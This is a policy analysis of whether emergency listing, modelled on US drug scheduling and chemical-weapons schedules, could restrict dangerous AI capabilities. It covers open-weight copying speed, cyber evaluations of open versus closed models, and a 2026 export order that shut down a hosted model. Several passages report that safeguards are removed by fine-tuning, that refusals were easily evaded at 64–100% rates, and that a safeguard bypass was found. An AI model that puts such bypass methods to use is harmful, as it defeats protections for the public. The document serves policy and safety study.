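# Whether emergency listing can work for AI capabilities that spread on release

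## How emergency listing controls a substance, and what differs with AI

A controlled list is a legal list of items that people may make, hold, sell or ship only under certain conditions. Narcotics laws, arms treaties and export rules all use such lists. Adding an item usually takes a long review, since a listing can suddenly make a lawful business criminal. In an emergency listing, an authority adds the item immediately for a limited time and does the full review while the controls apply.

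A power to act now and review later could appeal to lawmakers concerned about dangerous AI capabilities, because AI systems improve quickly and evidence about their risks comes slowly. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. Emergency listing comes from drug control, though, and relies on a fact too obvious there to need stating in the statute: after the order, the drug still exists in a finite amount that officers can seize.

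### Temporary scheduling in US drug law

The US Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules, with the strictest controls in schedule I. The ordinary process for adding a drug is slow. The Attorney General asks the Department of Health and Human Services for a scientific and medical evaluation, considers eight factors, including the drug's pharmacology, the state of knowledge about it and the risk of dependence, and then holds a formal rulemaking with an opportunity for a hearing. If the health department recommends against control, the Attorney General cannot list the drug.

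Section 811(h) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code removes most of these steps. The head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), acting under authority delegated by the Attorney General, must find that temporarily placing the substance in schedule I is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The DEA must then publish a notice of the intended order and its grounds, send a matching notice to the health department, and wait at least 30 days. The health department may comment but can no longer block the listing. The DEA has to consider only three of the eight factors: the history and current pattern of abuse; the scope, duration and significance of abuse; and the risk to public health. Courts cannot review the order.

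Emergency listing is checked by a time limit, as the order lapses after two years. The Attorney General can extend it by up to one year, but only while the ordinary proceedings are under way. Congress doubled both limits in 2012, when the order lasted one year and the extension six months. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) used the extension to keep CUMYL-PEGACLONE, a synthetic cannabinoid that the DEA had listed in December 2023, under control until 12 December 2026.

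Emergency listing can take months. One order in the DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) covers three opioids that chemists make from compounds in kratom, a plant whose leaves people traditionally chew or brew as tea. The DEA wrote to the health department on 15 December 2025, and the department replied on 20 January 2026 that it had no objection. The public notice followed on 6 July, and the order took effect on 26 August, 51 days after the notice and a little over eight months after the first letter. One of the three opioids, mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, had been appearing in consumer products since 2024. By May 2026 the DEA's toxicology programme had found it in at least 56 overdose cases, 48 of them fatal.

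Some of that delay comes from how the power is designed. The three factors mostly concern harm that has already happened, and the statute directs officials to consider actual abuse, diversion from legitimate channels and clandestine manufacture. Much of this evidence can't exist until a drug has reached people. Officials can tolerate the delay with a drug, though it allowed terrible harm in this case, because a late order still cuts off the supply from then on.

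### What happens to the drug after the order

From the day the kratom order took effect, schedule I penalties have applied to anyone who makes, distributes, imports, exports or possesses the three opioids outside the rules. Companies and laboratories need a registration to keep handling them, and everyone else must get rid of their stock. In October 2025 the DEA (2025) listed seven nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids, in one temporary order. According to PolicyRisk's summary of that order, *DEA Slaps Seven Deadly Opioids into Schedule I Lockdown*, holders who did not want or could not get a registration had to surrender their stock.

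After an emergency listing, the existing supply shrinks as some holders hand it over, the police seize some, and users consume the rest. Replacing it means making and shipping more, which is now a crime, and firms that are easy to identify and locate tend to stop. Three days after the kratom order took effect, Rivas (2026), in *Kansas City kratom company destroys $10 million in products after DEA crackdown*, reported that CBD American Shaman, the maker of many of the products, had destroyed $10 million worth of them. In the order, the DEA had cited one of the company's web pages, for chewable pseudoindoxyl tablets.

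These controls do not end a trade completely. A clandestine laboratory can keep operating, and stopping it then depends on ordinary police work. But the laboratory has to keep buying materials and making new doses, and each purchase and each parcel gives police a chance to catch it.

A *control point* is a person, company or facility at which the state can enforce an order. The drug trade has many, from the chemical supplier and the tablet factory to the importer, the warehouse, the petrol station counter and the buyer's cupboard. If an order comes too late to stop the drug at one control point, the state can still stop it at another.

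### Novichok: structures in print, agents out of reach

One objection is that knowledge leaks from laboratories too, and lists of chemicals have survived it. The novichok nerve agents are the best test of this objection, because their chemical structures were published a decade before any treaty body acted.

Soviet chemists reportedly developed the novichok nerve agents from the 1970s on. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces what the public could know about them. By 2008, a memoir and at least two reference works had printed structures under that name, but the structures differed and outsiders could not tell which were right. In 2018, the scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, reviewed the literature and found no verifiable toxicity data and no commercial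 source for any of the chemicals.

In March 2018 someone used a novichok in Salisbury, England, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter, and in June the same chemical killed a person in nearby Amesbury. In response, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a listing that October. Russia made a rival proposal, and the treaty's members adopted a version of both on 27 November 2019. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the effective date, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. This was an ordinary amendment, without the speed of an emergency listing, but it is useful here for what it shows about information and material.

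The convention already treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone means to harm people with it, whether or not it is on a schedule, so the listing mainly added supervision. It brought the agents under the treaty's verification system, whose declaration duties are strictest for Schedule 1, according to the chemistry site Costanzi Research. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set out what members then had to do. The OPCW also added reference data on the new chemicals to its analytical database so that laboratories could recognise them in a sample.

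Supervision was still worth having after the 2008 books because they gave readers only a drawing. Making an agent from it takes precursor chemicals, a skilled chemist, and equipment for handling something that can kill the person making it. Declarations and inspections apply to those things just as well when the drawing is public.

The kratom opioids followed the same pattern at a lower level of danger. Scientists first described mitragynine pseudoindoxyl in 1974, and the first confirmed consumer product came fifty years later. MGM-15, the second drug in the DEA's order, reached shops eleven years after the research paper. Anyone could read the papers in the meantime. The drugs became a public hazard when somebody manufactured them, which is also when an order could first stop them.

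### The substitution problem

Lists have a standing weakness because makers can switch to variants that are not on them. In August 2020, some ten weeks after the novichok listing took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an unlisted nerve agent of the same group. The OPCW reported that the agent's structure combined features of two of the new entries.

The drafters had written the listing broadly, covering two whole families of molecules, each with four positions where the attached carbon chain could vary. In one family, two of the positions have 880 options each, and the other two have 386,760 possible combinations between them. Kelle calculates that this allows about 300 billion molecules, before counting ring-shaped variants and salts. The agent that poisoned Navalny was still outside the definition, and Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

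Drug officials expect manufacturers to switch to close variants of a listed drug, and they write their orders to cover them. The kratom order covers the isomers, esters, ethers and salts of each drug. It also covers a third opioid, MGM-16, which the DEA had not found on the consumer market but which a vendor's website had advertised for upcoming sale. In animals, MGM-16 is about 240 times as potent as morphine. The agency argued that listing MGM-15 without MGM-16 would have left manufacturers an obvious loophole.

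Even a good definition is useful only if someone can apply it. The national forensic drug laboratory database held only 19 reports of mitragynine pseudoindoxyl. The DEA attributed this partly to a lack of reference samples and the time laboratories need to develop a test for a new substance.

Still, the maker of a variant has to synthesize it and test whether it works, and the variant is another physical product with its own suppliers and shipments. Substitution therefore makes a list less effective only slowly, and officials can keep adding variants to it.

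### Weights, and who holds them

A modern AI model is stored as a file containing billions of numbers, called *weights*. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights until the model performs well, so the weights hold what it has learned. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Developers release models in two main ways, and the choice matters more for an emergency order than almost anything else about the model. A *hosted model* runs only on computers that its developer controls or has authorised. Users send requests and receive answers, but never hold its weights. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced models of comparable ability within a short time of each other in early 2025. OpenAI kept its weights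 private, while DeepSeek published them.

People who hold the weights can also change them. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little further on new data, which takes a tiny fraction of the effort of the original training. The result is a *derivative*, a term that also covers compressed and otherwise altered versions. Most fine-tuning is harmless, such as making a model better at legal German, but it can also remove the safeguards that a developer has trained into the model. Özcan and colleagues report that this can be done at minimal cost and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident.

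For a hosted model the comparison with drugs holds up rather well. There is a company with an address, and an order to that company can end everyone's access. In one respect the regulator is better off than the DEA, because the customers have no stock in their cupboards. (Someone may have stolen the file, or used the model's answers to train another one. These are real problems, but they are leaks from a system that otherwise responds to an order.)

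### Four differences once the weights are public

The comparison between substances and AI fails at four points for open weights, and a clause that addresses only one or two of them will not do much.

The first difference is that copying a model costs almost nothing. A drug maker has to buy ingredients for every batch, so an order restricting those ingredients works against every batch, whereas copying a weights file requires no ingredients. Özcan and colleagues point out that people can download, copy and redistribute the file freely and indefinitely, and that the developer cannot recall it. Every downloader becomes a possible supplier, and many are unknown or in other countries. A legal ban would face the same problem as existing licence terms. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

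Easy copying also makes one of the safeguards of US drug law counterproductive when applied to AI. The law's thirty days of public notice give a tablet maker time to comment, or to sell off stock that users will soon consume. If the same notice preceded an order against an open-weight model, people around the world would learn which file to download and by when.

Drugs also get used up, which is why a late order against one still works. The kratom order cites a patient who was taking nine tablets a day. At that rate a hoard of a hundred lasts eleven days, and larger supplies eventually run out too. A copy of a model does not wear out with use. Seizing nine tenths of a drug supply removes nine tenths of the doses, but deleting nine tenths of the copies of a model does not reduce the capability, because anyone with a remaining copy can restore the full number by the evening.

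The third difference, which the novichok case illustrates, is that published weights are a finished product. Readers of the 2008 books still had years of dangerous chemistry to do, during which inspectors could hope to find them. A person who downloads weights has no such work ahead, because the developer has already paid for training, the expensive step. Published training methods are closer to a recipe, since the reader still has to find the data and computing power. The capability alone may also not be enough to cause harm. If a model helps its user plan a chemical weapon, the user still needs the chemicals, and the older controls on those remain in force. But if the harm is digital, as with an attack on a computer network, there may be no physical step left.

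The last difference is that a small change to a model makes a different file. Changing one number in a billion leaves the model's behavior the same, but the file no longer matches a list that identifies it by its exact contents. A drafter can address this by listing the model "and all its derivatives", as the DEA does with esters and salts, but someone must then show that a given file is a derivative. A chemist can work out the structure of an unknown powder and compare it with the schedule, though Kelle notes that even this is beyond most of the officials who have to apply the schedules. An unknown weights file contains billions of numbers, and an inspector has to run the model and test it to learn what it can do. There are also many files to check, since Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025. One person with some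 data and rented computers can make a new derivative, without the capable laboratory that a new nerve agent requires.

An AI model can't do anything without a physical computer to run it, and the strongest models need a great many computers. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and that models now use more computing power to work out answers, in addition to the power used to train them. Data centres have owners, addresses and electricity bills, so they can serve as control points much as factories do. How much this helps depends on the size of the model. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in mid-2025 were about 400 times as large as others, and a model at the small end of that range hardly needs a data centre.

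An order can therefore still reach a company that hosts a model, a developer that has not yet published its weights, and the owner of a large computing facility. It reaches very little of what people have already downloaded. Even where an order is effective, other developers may develop the same capability independently, and open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones by months. This makes the order's timing more important than its wording or penalties, and leaves open the question of when an order can still change who has the capability.

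## Estimating how long a capability stays containable

An order keeps a capability from spreading only if it takes effect first, and several things have to happen before it can. Someone must find out that a model has the capability, an authority must decide to restrict it, and whoever receives the order must carry it out. The timing test for an emergency listing is therefore:

detection time + decision time + compliance time < spread time

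An AI capability can spread in two ways, at very different speeds. *Copy time* is how long released weights take to reach people whom an order cannot reach. *Catch-up time* is how long another developer takes to reach the same capability, by its own research or by imitation, and this can happen even if the first developer never publishes anything. If the clock starts on the day the first developer has a working model, then:

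spread time = the smaller of (time until publication + copy time) and (catch-up time)

The first of these is almost entirely the time until publication, because copying takes so little time. For the second, the catch-up that matters is by a developer who publishes weights or works beyond the authority's reach, since the authority can issue a separate order to a rival that hosts its model in the same country.

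### Copy time

The minimum time needed to copy a model is its file size divided by the connection speed. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at 4 bits each, takes up 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes. Copying it over a 1 gigabit per second connection, which some homes have, would take at least 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, its file would be 1.4 terabytes. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size as 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Moonshot AI used a 4-bit format, but such formats also store scaling factors, and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision.

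The file soon got smaller. *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026) is a compressed derivative dated 28 July, the day after the weights came out, and it takes up 865 gibibytes, about 60% of the original. Its maker did not own enough hardware to run it. Later versions by qtum, in *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, go down to 503 gibibytes. Compression this heavy usually costs some accuracy, but it makes the model quicker to pass on. Transfer times at full line speed are as follows:

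| File | Size | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second | Copies in 30 days at 1 gigabit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8 trillion parameters at exactly 4 bits | 1.40 TB | 31 hours | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | about 230 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes | about 208 |
| Compressed version of 28 July | 0.93 TB | 21 hours | 2.1 hours | 12 minutes | about 349 |
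| Smallest later version | 0.54 TB | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 7 minutes | about 600 |

Servers and disks often run below these speeds, and a large download can fail and restart. These delays hardly affect the conclusion, because downloading the full model takes only a day and a half even on the slowest line in the table. The last column applies the 30-day notice period of US drug law to a model whose weights are already public. In that time, Kimi K3 could be downloaded about 208 times over one ordinary fast line.

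The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's model, *Kimi-K3* (2026), carried a public countdown to the release, and 1,821 people were waiting with just under seven hours left. Half an hour before the release, the number was nearly 3,700, according to 李 (2026), in *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首*. More than 4,000 users "liked" the model in the first thirty minutes, the fastest start in the site's history. Huawei and Alibaba announced same-day support in China, as did the computing firms Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks abroad. Willison found seven companies selling access to the model on the day of release. Some of them probably had the files in advance, since preparing such a large model for paying customers usually takes longer than an evening. If so, other companies had copies on their computers before the weights were public.

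Copy time depends on how soon the first complete copy reaches someone who will ignore the order and share it. For Kimi K3, this happened within a day at most, and probably within a few hours. Download counts measure popularity instead, and they vary widely between models. The page for *Kimi K3 GGUF* (2026), another derivative, which its maker converted on 29 July, showed 174 downloads in a month. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that a month after release an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had a tenth of the downloads of DeepSeek's R1.

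A dangerous model can also be smaller than this. GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. It has about a ninth as many parameters as Kimi K3, yet US government testers rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model they had seen. At 4 bits per parameter, it could be transferred over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in 21 minutes.

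### Safeguards after release

Fast copying is more worrying because most of a model's safeguards can't be enforced once its weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, screen requests with separate programs called classifiers, and ban users, but only while it controls access. After the weights are released, the main remaining safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests, and fine-tuning can often undo that.

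CAISI made the same point about GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, even though that model seemed harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models.

Several recent open models had weak safeguards. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals without much trouble. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple attacks on GLM-5.3's safeguards succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison deserves some caution because Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. However, government testers at AISI also found weak safeguards in other open models.

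These percentages are for getting past safeguards that are still in place. Removing the safeguards is worse for an authority, because once one person has done it, everyone else can download the resulting derivative. An authority applying the timing test should therefore not count an open-weight model's safeguards as extra time.

### Catch-up time: the July 2026 study

If a developer keeps its weights private, how long a capability stays containable depends on the developer's rivals. AISI's July study is the most detailed public attempt to measure this for cyberattack skills. AISI matched the leading open-weight models with closed (hosted) models that had performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates.

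AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 needed a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight needed an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes.

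On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. This was true at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed on par with Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about twenty machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. On average it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

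AISI estimated from both tests together that GLM-5.2 lagged by four to seven months. It had earlier estimated a lag of six to ten months from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its costs may have differed. Still, once an open model has caught up, its price is unlikely to deter an attacker who could have afforded the closed one.

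The lag is approximate for several reasons. AISI regards the network attack as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has few such simulations. A model may also stall in them either because it lacks the hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the open models to perform their best, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The networks had no defenders watching for intruders. The results cover only cyberattacks, so a drafter worried about biological weapons would need a separate measurement, with no good reason to assume the lag would be the same.

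The most important caveat is that GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the April 2026 jumps in cyber capability. That month, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat them.

### Kimi K3 and the jumps of April 2026

The British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 was an early check. They tested the model while Moonshot was still hosting it and published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

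One of the tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns points for how far it gets. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

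In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The institutes had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The two findings are compatible, although this gap looks much wider than four to seven months. The July study measured the age of the closed models that an open model could match. The joint evaluation compared an open model with the best closed models of the day, which had just made a very large jump, so the open model could be only months behind them and still be far less capable.

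The lag also depends on which achievement counts. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do that, in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An open-weight developer therefore needed only about three months to match a single success, but longer to match the reliability of the best closed models, which finished six or seven times out of ten. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can retry at low cost. A clause that lists a capability has to specify which standard applies, and that choice changes how much time the authority has.

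The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's training data explains why it was weaker at hacking than at other things. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, had accused Moonshot of *distillation*, or training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that skill. If this explanation is right, safeguards on hosted models lengthen catch-up time for the capabilities they cover. But it is a hypothesis about one model, and GLM-5.2 doesn't fit it well as a general rule. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to a December 2025 model overall and to a February 2026 model on cyber tasks, so it lagged less in hacking than in general ability.

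### Whether the lag has held since

Later models settled much of the question that AISI had left open. In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete working attacks on its own. Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 by mid-August, so the interval was closer to four months. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, but this did not stop a rival from reaching a similar ability. However, GPT-5.5 had made a comparable jump in the same month as Mythos Preview's announcement and may have helped show how it could be done.

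Other measurements show a slightly longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. An index pools many tests, so a model can acquire one dangerous skill early and still have a low overall score.

The latest figures come from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). On three new simulated networks with stronger security, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. Moonshot opened access to K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, so the lag was four months to the hosted version and five to the weights. Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's strongest model, and neither it nor K3.1 Pro completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that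 the gap had "broadly held" while the capability of openly available models had risen.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5, perhaps because general skill at programming and planning carries over to attacks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Kimi K3's weights had been public since July, so in principle anyone with enough computing power and expertise could have started from the same file. A published model can therefore shorten the catch-up time for capabilities it does not yet have.

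Closed models have since moved ahead again. On 1 December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. Zero Energy has better defences than "The Last Ones" and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra was available by 23 October, when Moonshot compared its own model with it. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match that result between late February and late May 2027.

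Estimates of how far open models trail the leading ones need some caution, because they depend on the tests used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set should not be used to measure the whole history of the gap. Old tests become too easy to separate the best models, while new ones may favour whatever the leading developers have just learned to do. It is somewhat reassuring that the measurements here used different tests and still mostly fall between four and seven months. For planning, four months is the safer number, or three if a single success counts as having the capability.

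### What fits into each interval

Even if an authority detected the danger at the moment of publication and everyone in its jurisdiction obeyed at once, it would have to decide within the few hours it takes to download the weights. To prevent copying, an authority has to detect the danger, decide what to do and secure compliance before the weights are public.

The time between public access to a model and the release of its weights can be short. Moonshot opened access to the hosted Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July. The joint evaluation took seven of those days, which left four for a government to issue an order and for a company in another country to comply. Moonshot allowed a similar interval for K3.1 Pro, announcing it on 23 October and promising the weights by 4 November. AISI published its results on that model 46 days after the announcement, when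 the weights were already out. Testers may know their findings well before they publish them, but a government that begins testing when the public gets access will often run out of time.

An emergency order against a hosted model can take effect before open-weight models catch up, if the authority acts quickly. If detection takes the same 46 days, the decision takes the 51 days that the DEA needed between its public notice and its kratom order, and the company complies within a day, the total is 98 days. With open-weight models four to seven months behind, the order would take effect between three and a half weeks and just under four months before they caught up. If the authority needed the eight months that the kratom case took from the first letter, open-weight models would catch up before the order began.

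Even a timely order only delays a capability's spread. AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders, and the restricted release of Mythos Preview suggests what they can do with it. Fasano and colleagues say defenders with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The lag also affects how long an order should last. A drug listing runs for two years, but a two-year restriction on a hosted model would probably outlast its purpose by well over a year, unless the authority could also hold back the open-weight models that caught up in the meantime.

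## Restricting a hosted model after release

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to a hosted model three days after its release. The order worked much like an emergency listing, though nobody called it one. It took effect at once, and officials reviewed the evidence with the company while the order was in force.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 therefore had exceptional hacking skills, and only the safeguards prevented ordinary users from using them.

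Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of the safeguards. *Echoes of Export Control Past* (Forecast International, 2026) collects press reports of what followed. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted US officials. The Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and indicated that the National Security Agency had verified the bypass. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

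At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It immediately needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable or Mythos, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, so Anthropic had complied within about seven hours. Its other models stayed available.

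Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July.

On timing alone, the order did very well. Detection, decision and compliance took about three days from launch. By comparison, when the DEA listed three opioids made from kratom compounds in 2026, 51 days passed between the public notice and the order taking effect. The first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did not appear until October. An order after release can work within hours if one company controls every running copy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their cloud services, but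 only with Anthropic's permission, so Anthropic could end access there too.

### A letter to one company

US export law restricts the export of items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these rules and normally works from a public list. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement starts immediately, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as fairly routine for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

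The letter also did not go through most of the checks inside government. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed it and that none had to. The State, Defense and Energy departments all take part in reviewing an ordinary licence application, as S&P Global (2026) reported from the hearing.

The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security, which comes close to a power of emergency listing. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for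 using these grounds to impose a licence requirement on every foreign person worldwide.

A bipartisan group of four House members questioned both grounds in an 18 June letter to Lutnick (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for interim controls, and what facts showed a risk of military intelligence use.

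Mayer Brown points to an alternative within existing law. Once BIS identifies the technical features that concern it, it could publish an entry under 0Y521, a holding category on the export control list. Every developer would then know the threshold, and BIS would be restricting a kind of model instead of one company's products.

### Whether access is an export

A user of a hosted model sends a question and receives an answer. Whether anything has been exported depends on what the law treats as the controlled item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) distinguishes three candidates.

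The weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But they never leave the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees who handle them but not ordinary users. A government could instead control dangerous answers. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Controlling answers would support a ban on all foreign access only if the company's filters couldn't stop the dangerous ones. The broadest option is to treat any access to the running model as an export, which is how Anthropic read the letter.

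BIS's record counts against the broadest option. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or source code behind it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument based on how the rules treat ordinary programs. Giving a foreigner in the United States source code, which programmers write, can count as an export, but giving them object code, which computers run, does not, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code. According to the essay, Commerce would probably reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, but the same reasoning should then cover object code.

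Congress has also acted as if BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* finds the House text broad enough to cover hosted AI models, while the Senate text covers only rented computing infrastructure. IAPS also doubts that the June letter clearly covered remote access. The letter's wording concerned sending or taking the model out of the country, so Anthropic may have shut down more than it had to, though its broad reading was sensible given the possible criminal penalties and the lack of time to ask.

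Some lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, though he wrote before the letter became public. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, found the government's case persuasive. Loveless argues that export controls have long covered software and intangible technology, and that if a bypass might give foreigners a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good argument for having an emergency power, but it is weaker as a reading of the existing power because Loveless does not address the advisory opinions.

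No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The next company to receive such a letter could bring the same challenge.

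### How serious the bypass was

The government did not publish its evidence. Sacks wrote that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Kessler told the House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre.

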